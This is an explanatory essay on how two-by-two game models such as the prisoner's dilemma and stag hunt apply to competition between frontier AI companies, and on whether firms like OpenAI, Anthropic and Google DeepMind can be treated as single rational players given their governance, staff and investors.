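# The limits of two-by-two game models of competition between frontier AI companies

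## What a two-by-two game is and how it is applied to AI companies

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A two-by-two game is one of its smallest models, with two players, two possible actions for each, and therefore four possible outcomes. Philosophers and social scientists have used such games to study disarmament, vaccination and the pollution of lakes. More recently, journalists and researchers have applied them to frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They are trying to explain why these companies keep developing AI at full speed when several of their own leaders say development should slow down.

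The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

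### Building the table

In the AI version, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to restrain, which means holding development to a safer pace, or race, which means developing as fast as possible. Each company assigns each outcome a payoff, a number for how much it values that outcome. The letters below are standard in game theory, and the numbers are only illustrative.

- T, the "temptation", is 5. The company races while its rival restrains, and it pulls ahead.
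- R, the "reward", is 3. Both restrain, so neither gains on the other and both have more time to make their systems safe.
- P, the "punishment", is 1. Both race, so again neither gains on the other, but both now run a greater risk.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", is 0. The company restrains alone, loses its place, and still faces whatever danger its rival creates.

Each row of the table is an action of A, and each column is an action of B. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

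| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this layout the strategic form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that they commonly use it for games in which the players choose at the same time.

Comparing A's two payoffs for each action B could take shows what A will do. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing, so racing is A's best reply. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so racing is again the best reply. An action that is the best reply whatever the other player does is called a dominant action. A company with a dominant action does not need to predict its rival's action or know its rival's payoffs. B's payoffs are the same as A's, so B races as well. Each company gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

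Looking for equilibria gives the same result. An equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both companies show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, a company that switches to restraint drops from 1 to 0. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both than mutual restraint.

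### Five games from the same four numbers

That argument depends on three comparisons. Whether T or R is larger determines what a company does when its rival restrains itself, and whether P or S is larger determines what it does when its rival races. The comparison between R and P does not affect either company's choice, but the result is called a dilemma because both companies would have preferred mutual restraint (R) to the mutual racing they ended up with (P).

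Swapping the values of T and R turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, swapping P and S turns it into chicken, and swapping R and P turns it into deadlock. Swapping both T with R and P with S gives the harmony game.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Values of T, R, P, S | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
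| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Both restrain or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | One races and the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| Harmony | R, T, S, P | 3, 5, 0, 1 | Both restrain |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can leave and catch a hare alone. (Some writers leave the order of T and P open when they define the game.) Applied to AI, it describes companies that see no advantage in racing against a rival that has slowed down, but would race rather than be left behind by one that has not. The obstacle to slowing down is a lack of trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust would not help, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would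 hold back.

In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the AI version, the companies regard mutual racing as the worst outcome, worse than falling behind, so each would give way if it were sure that the other would not. There are two equilibria, one with A ahead and one with B ahead, and the ranking doesn't determine which one occurs. In deadlock, the companies are content to race, so they have no problem to solve, whatever outsiders may think. The table shows a single ranking for harmony, but the label covers any ranking with R above T and S above P, because these conditions make restraint dominant.

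### Ranked payoffs, measured payoffs and the other games

The predictions in that table depend only on the order of the payoffs. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 100, 99, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both companies would still race. Game theorists call payoffs ordinal, or ranked, when only their order matters. Ranked payoffs also don't have to be comparable between players, so a 3 for Anthropic and a 3 for OpenAI need not represent the same benefit.

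The sizes of the payoffs matter once a company has to weigh chances, so the payoffs must be cardinal (measured), not just ranked. If A in the stag hunt thinks B is equally likely to restrain or race, restraining gives A an average of 2.5 (half of 5 plus half of 0) and racing gives 2 (half of 3 plus half of 1), so A restrains. If R falls from 5 to 3.5, the ranking is the same and the game is still a stag hunt, but restraining averages only 1.75, so A races. A should restrain if it puts the chance of B's restraint above one third when R is 5, or above two thirds when R is 3.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who treats the other's two actions as equally likely should race when T + P is greater than R + S.

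How the payoffs are measured also matters within the prisoner's dilemma, though less. If the two companies agreed to toss a coin for the right to race alone, each would average 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. If T were 7 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, and both would prefer the coin toss. Some authors rule this out by requiring in the definition that R be at least the average of T and S.

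These five games are a small selection. One player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players ranking them independently make 24 × 24 = 576 games. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) starts its count from this figure. Many of the 576 are the same game written differently. Ignoring the order of the rows and columns leaves 144, and also ignoring which player is A and which is B leaves 78, the number Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer published in 1966. Allowing ties between outcomes raises the count to 726. Giving each player a third action raises it to nearly two billion, even without ties, according to Williams, who worked out the exact figure as a mathematics student at Portland State University.

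Only 12 of the 78 games are symmetric, meaning that both players have the same ranking, and all five games in the table above are among them. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) notes that few of the other 66 had established names before a researcher proposed a systematic naming scheme in 2015. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for language models, reports that of the 144 games in the list, 108 have exactly one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. In a game with none, whatever the two players do, one of them would gain by switching.

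An unnamed game can still resemble a familiar one. If A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B has those of a stag hunt, B prefers to restrain itself when A does. But racing is dominant for A, and if B knows A's ranking, it can predict that A will race, so it races too. Both get 1, though both would have preferred mutual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma because B has to know something about A, not just its own payoffs, to decide.

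### The table in the debate of 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The statement does not name a game, but on 30 July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". According to Axios, a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or country that slowed alone could lose out commercially, strategically and technologically. In the notation above, the possible gain from slowing together puts R above P, and the possible loss from slowing alone puts S below P.

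A prisoner's dilemma also needs T above R, which means that a company would race even against a rival that had slowed. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, a September opinion piece in the Financial Express, comes closer to making this claim. It imagines that OpenAI decides its next model needs another six months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google carries on, which is the cell of the table where one company gets S. It then adds that everyone may benefit from a slower race, "while each participant has an incentive to keep running."

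*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lays out the full argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting it. On that view, Anthropic and OpenAI (or the United States and China) would both prefer that neither build the most powerful AI, yet each prefers to build it regardless of what the other does, which by definition makes building it a dominant action.

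A company that fears a catastrophe may still prefer P, racing together, to S, restraining alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (9 September 2026) described the choice as slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and losing control. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, offers a reason to press ahead. In its model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joined the race. A firm that stays out therefore gives up the chance of winning without escaping the disaster. The model has many firms dividing resources between speed and safety, so it is not a two-by-two game.

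People often reason this way without mentioning game theory. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. An Associated Press report on their statements, published in The Times of Israel as *The problem with slowing down AI*, noted that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time. It listed domestic and global competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles, and its headline gave the reason for the impasse as "No one wants to cede the frontier." In the table's terms, the three companies can be read as players who prefer R to P but refuse to risk S.

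By the end of that month OpenAI was holding back its newest model over security risks, and the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port again compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. According to Daily Baltic's summary, *AI developers face a classic prisoner’s dilemma* (2026), Port thinks a market leader would risk slowing down only if it could restrain its competitors with an even more powerful model. Researchers also apply the game to states, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND do in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a single round of the game between the United States and China.

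### Assumptions behind the table

Anyone who fills in the table for two real companies makes six assumptions in doing so.

- Each company is one player with one ranking of the four outcomes. OpenAI prefers one outcome to another in the way that a single prisoner does, and disagreements inside the company do not appear in the numbers.
- Everyone else is fixed background. Investors, governments, customers and employees may be part of the reason why T is 5 and R is 3, but they make no moves of their own, and the numbers stay put while the companies decide.
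- The companies know the payoffs. Standard game theory goes further and supposes that each also knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A strict prisoner's dilemma can do with less, since each company needs only its own four numbers.
- The description of the game does not alter it. The payoffs are the same whether the people involved speak of a race, a market or a shared safety problem.
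- There are two actions. Every policy that a company might adopt counts either as restraining or as racing, with nothing in between and no third option such as leaving the field.
- Both companies move once, and neither sees the other's move before making its own. They are in the position of the two prisoners, who cannot read each other's notes to the jailer and get no second night in the cells.

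## Whether a company can be treated as one rational player

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". People often talk about companies this way, as if each had a mind, and this is usually harmless.

Treating a company as one player in the table requires two things to be nearly true. The company must have one consistent ranking of the outcomes, so that if it prefers R to T and T to P, it also prefers R to P. It must also act on that ranking, so that if it prefers T to R, it races when its rival holds back.

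Social scientists call an organisation that meets these conditions a unitary actor. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) lists the conditions for governments: one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives, and a single estimate of what follows from each alternative. The last condition is easy to overlook. Two people at an AI company may want the same things and still rank R and P differently because one thinks a catastrophe is much more likely than the other does.

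### Coalitions, routines and managers

The organisation theorist James March doubted that firms have goals of their own. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces this view to March's 1962 paper "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" and to the book he published with Richard Cyert a year later. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," Cyert and March wrote. They saw a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully settle their differences. In this view, the executive is a "political broker" who keeps the support of enough of them to get anything done.

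Executives win support within a firm partly with money, but also with authority, personal treatment and, above all, promises about policy. Those promises shape what the firm tries to do. Gibbons gives the example of a dean who wins over most of a business school's faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in July 2023, when the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Cyert and March would probably have seen this as a payment to the part of the coalition most worried about safety. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

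If a firm's goals result from this kind of bargaining, its ranking of the four outcomes can change whenever the coalition changes, even if its rival and its technology stay the same.

Allison's objection is about action more than goals. He argued that most analysts explain what a government does by finding a goal that would make the action sensible, and that they should also look at routine. For example, by 7 December 1941 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and reports that Japanese diplomats were burning their papers. A rational actor with this information would have moved the fleet out of Pearl Harbor and sent up air patrols, but the Navy did the same things on 7 December as on the day before. Allison concluded that an organisation's current behaviour is the most reliable guide to what it will do next.

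An AI company has routines too. If it has booked data centres, scheduled training runs and promised customers a new model by spring, it will probably still be racing next month, even if its leaders now favour mutual restraint. An outsider who sees only the racing can't tell whether the company is following its routines or racing because that is its dominant action.

Allison's other alternative explains policy as the result of bargaining among officials. He compares foreign policy to a chess game on a screen, where the viewer sees the moves but not who makes them. At first the viewer assumes there is a single player. Then the black rook makes a move that loses black a knight and gains black nothing, but leaves the rook as the king's chief guardian. After a few games like that, the viewer might suspect that several players with separate aims share control of the pieces.

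The historian Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Allison's models are perhaps safer to use as a reminder of what a single-actor explanation can miss than as a replacement for it.

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, started from a narrower conflict, between a company's owners and the managers who run it for them. They assumed that everyone maximises their own welfare, so a manager will not always act in the owners' interests. The owners can spend money on monitoring the manager, and the manager can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), but some divergence usually remains. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of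 the spending on monitoring, the spending on bonding and the loss from the remaining divergence.

A small difference between the owners' payoffs and the chief executive's can change the game. Suppose the owners have the stag hunt values from the earlier table, where T is 3 and R is 5. The chief executive shares these values but also enjoys running the leading company, which is worth another 3 to her if the company races alone. Her T is therefore 6 and her R is 5, so she is in a prisoner's dilemma. The owners would choose restraint if they trusted the rival to do the same, but she would race anyway. To make her prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the owners would have to raise her R or lower her T by more than 1.

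Jensen and Meckling also called the firm a "legal fiction". They argued that it behaves like a market, in which people with conflicting aims reach some balance. People often think of firms as persons with motives, though they rarely think of the wheat market that way. Firms can still be predictable, since economists predict markets with some success. But the result of many people's choices may not match any single ranking of outcomes.

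### When a majority has no ranking

Letting a company's members vote might produce a single ranking. Suppose company A has three equally large groups, all of which rank S, restraining alone, last. They rank the other outcomes as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | R, mutual restraint | T, racing alone | P, mutual racing |
| Product executives | T, racing alone | P, mutual racing | R, mutual restraint |
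| Staff who fear concentrated power | P, mutual racing | R, mutual restraint | T, racing alone |

The safety staff want everyone to slow down, but if anyone is going to race, they would rather it be only their own company. The product executives want a lead or, failing that, open competition rather than holding back. The third group wants several companies at the frontier. It worries that a joint slowdown would lock in today's leaders, and worries even more about any one company pulling ahead, including its own.

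Each group's ranking is consistent, but when the groups vote on two outcomes at a time, the majority's preferences form a cycle. The safety staff and the third group prefer R to T, so R wins by two groups to one. T beats P with the votes of the safety staff and the product executives, and P beats R with the votes of the product executives and the third group. No three numbers can represent these majority preferences, because R would have to be larger than T, T larger than P, and P larger than R. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

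Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. If the first vote is between T and P, T wins and then loses to R, which suits the safety staff. An executive who wants T can get it by starting with P against R. Starting with R against T makes P the final winner.

Despite the cycle, company A still has a best reply to each of B's actions. If B restrains, A must choose between R and T, and a majority prefers restraint. If B races, A must choose between P and S, and everyone prefers racing. These are the same best replies as in a stag hunt. But A has no consistent ranking of mutual restraint and mutual racing. A majority prefers P to R in a direct vote, yet majorities also prefer R to T and T to P. A negotiator sent by A to discuss a joint slowdown could not say whether her own side would gain from one.

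The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. The encyclopedia entry *Rational Choice Theory* summarises the finding as showing that individual preferences do not add up to analogous collective ones. The philosopher Levi (1982) describes Arrow's work as the best-known recent effort to apply the standards of rational choice to social entities. Levi points out that such efforts are much older. Thomas Hobbes wrote about the "sovereign" in the same terms whether he meant a person, a parliament or the whole citizenry.

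Arrow's theorem shows only that a cycle can happen. If three voters each rank three options at random, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in eighteen. No cycle can occur if all the voters agree that a particular option is not the worst. The example produces a cycle only because R, T and P are each some voter's worst option.

Companies also don't usually settle such things by majority vote. A chief executive with the final say can impose her own consistent ranking on the company, and it lasts as long as she stays in charge and other people do what she tells them.

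### OpenAI in November 2023

Neither condition was secure at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and employees had no formal say. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

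On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she soon backed Altman's return. By Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.

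That Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

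The outside directors wanted a chief executive they could oversee, and Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's people and technology. The employees' motives are harder to separate. Many were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. The sale valued the company at about $86 billion.

Gibbons quotes the business executive Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that good organisations do not issue orders "that cannot or will not be obeyed." Gibbons adds that most economic models don't include orders, and the boss's decisions simply take effect. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. An analyst who treated these five days as the choices of one player would have to explain why that player fired its chief executive on Friday and took him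 back on Tuesday, having learned nothing new about its rivals.

There is weaker evidence that the fight was between people who wanted restraint and people who wanted to race. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI has published only a summary of that review. Toner gave a rather different account in a podcast interview that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

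Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. If the merger had happened, two of the players in the table would have become one.

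The episode is therefore good evidence that no single person or body could decide for OpenAI, but it gives little information about how the different groups ranked R, T and P.

### Who controls the companies

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic has the same legal form but chooses its directors differently. Google DeepMind is not a separate company in this sense.

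| | Who has formal control | What qualifies that control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | When the structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, and the Foundation owned only about 26% of the shares |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the directors | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent |
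| Google DeepMind | Its head reports to the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes at Alphabet |

Google DeepMind has the simplest chain of command. Its founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. This makes Alphabet the player, but Alphabet also has to consider how each outcome would affect its search, advertising and cloud businesses, so a ranking of outcomes that made sense for a standalone AI laboratory might be wrong for Alphabet.

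OpenAI's structure is harder to fit into the table. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general, its directors may consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. For other decisions, they also consider the shareholders. The company therefore has two official standards for ranking outcomes, but a decision to hold back a model for six months involves both safety and business. The directors may have to classify the decision before they can tell which standard applies.

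The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so two boards could both follow the law faithfully and still rank the same outcomes differently.

### The "as if" defence

Economists' best-known answer to such complaints is Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but someone who assumed that he did would predict his shots well. Friedman thought firms similarly behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they were seeking to maximise their expected returns, however their managers actually decide, because a firm that strayed too far from this would be unlikely to last. If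 he is right, it hardly matters that OpenAI is a coalition, provided that it acts as if it had a ranking of outcomes.

Friedman didn't think this excuses every model. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. He considered the conditions under which a theory works to be part of the theory. Someone who uses the table for AI companies therefore still has to explain why it should work for them, as the formula does for the ball.

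In a 1994 article on rational choice and social theory, Debra Satz and John Ferejohn offered a way to tell whether a company can be treated as one rational player. Protevi (2016) sets out their argument in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. They say that successful rational choice explanations often depend less on people's psychology than on a situation that leaves them few options. A peasant on the edge of starvation avoids risk whatever his temperament, since he couldn't survive a bad year. Firms in a competitive market seek profit, and political parties seek votes, so their behaviour is easier to predict than that of an individual voter. An analyst can expect such a firm to behave the same way under a different manager. Satz and Ferejohn conclude that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

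Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that rational choice theory can explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient even if it doesn't explain how the pattern began. For example, a company might have first raced out of scientific curiosity, but the pattern would still be resilient if any manager who slowed down soon lost investors and staff and had to speed up again. The events of November 2023 at OpenAI fit this quite well. The directors used their formal powers to change the company's leadership, and within five days the staff and Microsoft had helped to reverse the change.

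This defence, though, covers only part of what a prisoner's dilemma requires. Competition might plausibly make companies act as if they preferred T to R and P to S, because a company that passes up a lead or falls behind loses money. Those two preferences are enough to make racing dominant, but a prisoner's dilemma, unlike deadlock, also requires companies to prefer R to P. Competition has no obvious way of producing that preference, because no company has yet gone out of business for underrating the danger of mutual racing, and a catastrophe large enough to hurt one company might well hurt the others too. To compare R and P, an analyst has to find out what particular people at the companies believe and want, which the "as if" argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

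### Companies with room to choose

The condition of scarcity also fits some AI companies better than others. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, so they could probably survive a slowdown of several months. Their managers have more room to choose than Satz and Ferejohn's argument allows. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money. Martin notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. He thinks this gives even executives who sincerely want to stop a strong incentive to keep going. But good researchers are scarce too, and a rich company that slowed down might lose its best ones to a company that hadn't.

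Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes, so on large questions the company may be about as close to a single decision-maker as a big company gets. But Meta's ranking of possible outcomes is then his own. Shareholders who think he is giving up profits can sell their shares but can't outvote him, and a different founder in the same position might choose differently. An analyst could reasonably treat Meta as one player but could not work out its payoffs from market pressure alone.

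Unusual charters are the hardest case to judge, because they exist to let directors act against commercial pressure. The one dramatic attempt to use such powers, at OpenAI in 2023, failed, and defenders of the "as if" argument can fairly cite it. But the directors had given the staff almost no explanation, and their replacements concluded that the dispute was not about the pace of development. A board that explained itself, and asked for a slowdown that many of the staff already wanted, might do better. In September 2026 Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, so its leaders have some freedom to put off a commercial goal. But this shows only a limited freedom, since a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research.

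## How employees, investors and governments change the payoffs

A company's payoffs depend partly on people its executives don't control. Researchers may quit if the company races, investors may sell their shares if it slows down, and a government may fine it for racing or cancel its contracts for holding back. If these reactions are large enough, they change which two-by-two game describes the competition.

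### Adding costs to the table

This example starts from the prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. It assumes that racing now lowers a company's payoff by h, through departing staff or fines, and that restraint lowers it by v, through lost investment or contracts. The numbers below only illustrate the logic, since nobody has measured h or v for a real AI company.

If its rival shows restraint, the company gets 5 − h from racing and 3 − v from restraint, so it races as long as h − v is below 2. If its rival races, the company gets 1 − h from racing and 0 − v from restraint, so it races as long as h − v is below 1.

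| h − v | Example | Values of T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | h = 0, v = 2.5 | 5, 0.5, 1, −2.5 | Deadlock |
| Between −2 and 1 | h = 0.5, v = 0 | 4.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | h = 1.5, v = 0 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Chicken |
| Above 2 | h = 2.5, v = 0 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Harmony |

A small penalty for racing, h, doesn't change either company's behaviour. When h is 0.5, both companies still race and both are slightly worse off. When h is 1.5, they are in a game of chicken, where one races and the other gives way. This is little improvement for anyone worried about a single company getting far ahead. Both companies hold back regardless of what their rival does only when the penalty for racing exceeds any penalty for restraint by more than 2.

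Investors can also make restraint less attractive. If they punish it severely enough, the companies will no longer prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before.

The result also depends on which companies are penalized. Suppose a penalty falls only on a company that races while its rival restrains, perhaps because staff and customers think it is taking advantage of the rival's caution. A penalty of 2.5 lowers T from 5 to 2.5 and leaves R, P and S at 3, 1 and 0, which makes the game a stag hunt. Any penalty above 2 does this, although above 4, T also drops below P and the game is a stag hunt only under the looser definition. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because neither company is penalized when both race. If the 2.5 penalty fell on every company that raced, the game would be harmony.

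Some pressures against racing may affect only one company. If they lower A's payoff from racing by 2.5 and leave B's unchanged, A chooses restraint whatever B does, and B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Employees who care about safety could unintentionally cause this if most of them work at the same company.

### Two tables

The letters h and v stand for other people's decisions. An engineer deciding whether to resign considers what her company does and perhaps what its rival does. Companies know this, and they lobby, recruit and raise money partly to change what such people will do.

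*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with his party, legislature, ministries and the main interest groups. A sensible move at the first table may be foolish at the second, and a leader who can't satisfy the people at home may lose his job. The chief executive of an AI company also has a second table, with the board, staff and investors. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, they neglected the staff and investors.

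Putnam calls the set of agreements that a leader could get approved at home the leader's "win-set". Approval doesn't have to mean a vote. Putnam counts it as a failure to ratify if a government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund and the unions then refuse to cooperate. By that definition, an AI company's employees can veto an agreement by leaving.

Suppose A and B are discussing a joint slowdown. B's staff want it to last at least three months, and A's investors won't accept more than nine, so the companies could agree on any length in between. If A's investors lower their limit to five months, the range shrinks to three to five months, which favours A because it wanted a short slowdown anyway. If they lower it to two, no length is acceptable to both sides. A chief executive with impatient investors can therefore get better terms, but she also runs a greater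 risk of getting no agreement.

Pressure from employees, investors or governments can make a company break an agreement that its chief executive wants to keep. The two-by-two table doesn't distinguish this from deliberate cheating, because both appear as racing while the rival restrains. Putnam separates voluntary defection, where a player cheats because he benefits from it, from involuntary defection, where a negotiator cannot deliver what he promised. A chief executive might sincerely promise six months of restraint and then abandon it because her investors threaten to replace her. A fine that she pays herself wouldn't help much, since she already wanted to keep the promise. To prevent this kind of defection, the rival would have to find terms that her investors would accept.

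At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to lift price controls on American oil. The German government acted more than six months before Carter did. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Carter would have taken the benefit of the stimulus and done nothing in return, but he kept his promise. According to Putnam, the negotiators had worried more that Carter would be unable to deliver than that he would cheat.

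Foreign pressure also helped some leaders at home. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus, but without the summit he could not easily have got it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the banks. He pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". An AI executive who privately wants to slow down might welcome a rival's public demand that she do so.

### Employees

Staff from several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a count above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The senior signatories listed in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* include OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, along with the Anthropic co-founders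 Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down or threaten to leave. They described each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In the table's terms, they asked the US government to help reach R and didn't try to change h.

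The employees' open letter was easy for a company to support. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. A letter that a company can support without giving anything up isn't much of a penalty. It may still have been useful, because in a stag hunt each company needs to know that the other would hold back if it could, and the names of senior people at both companies are some evidence of that.

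Resignations lower a company's payoff more directly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), added that the company had no plan yet.

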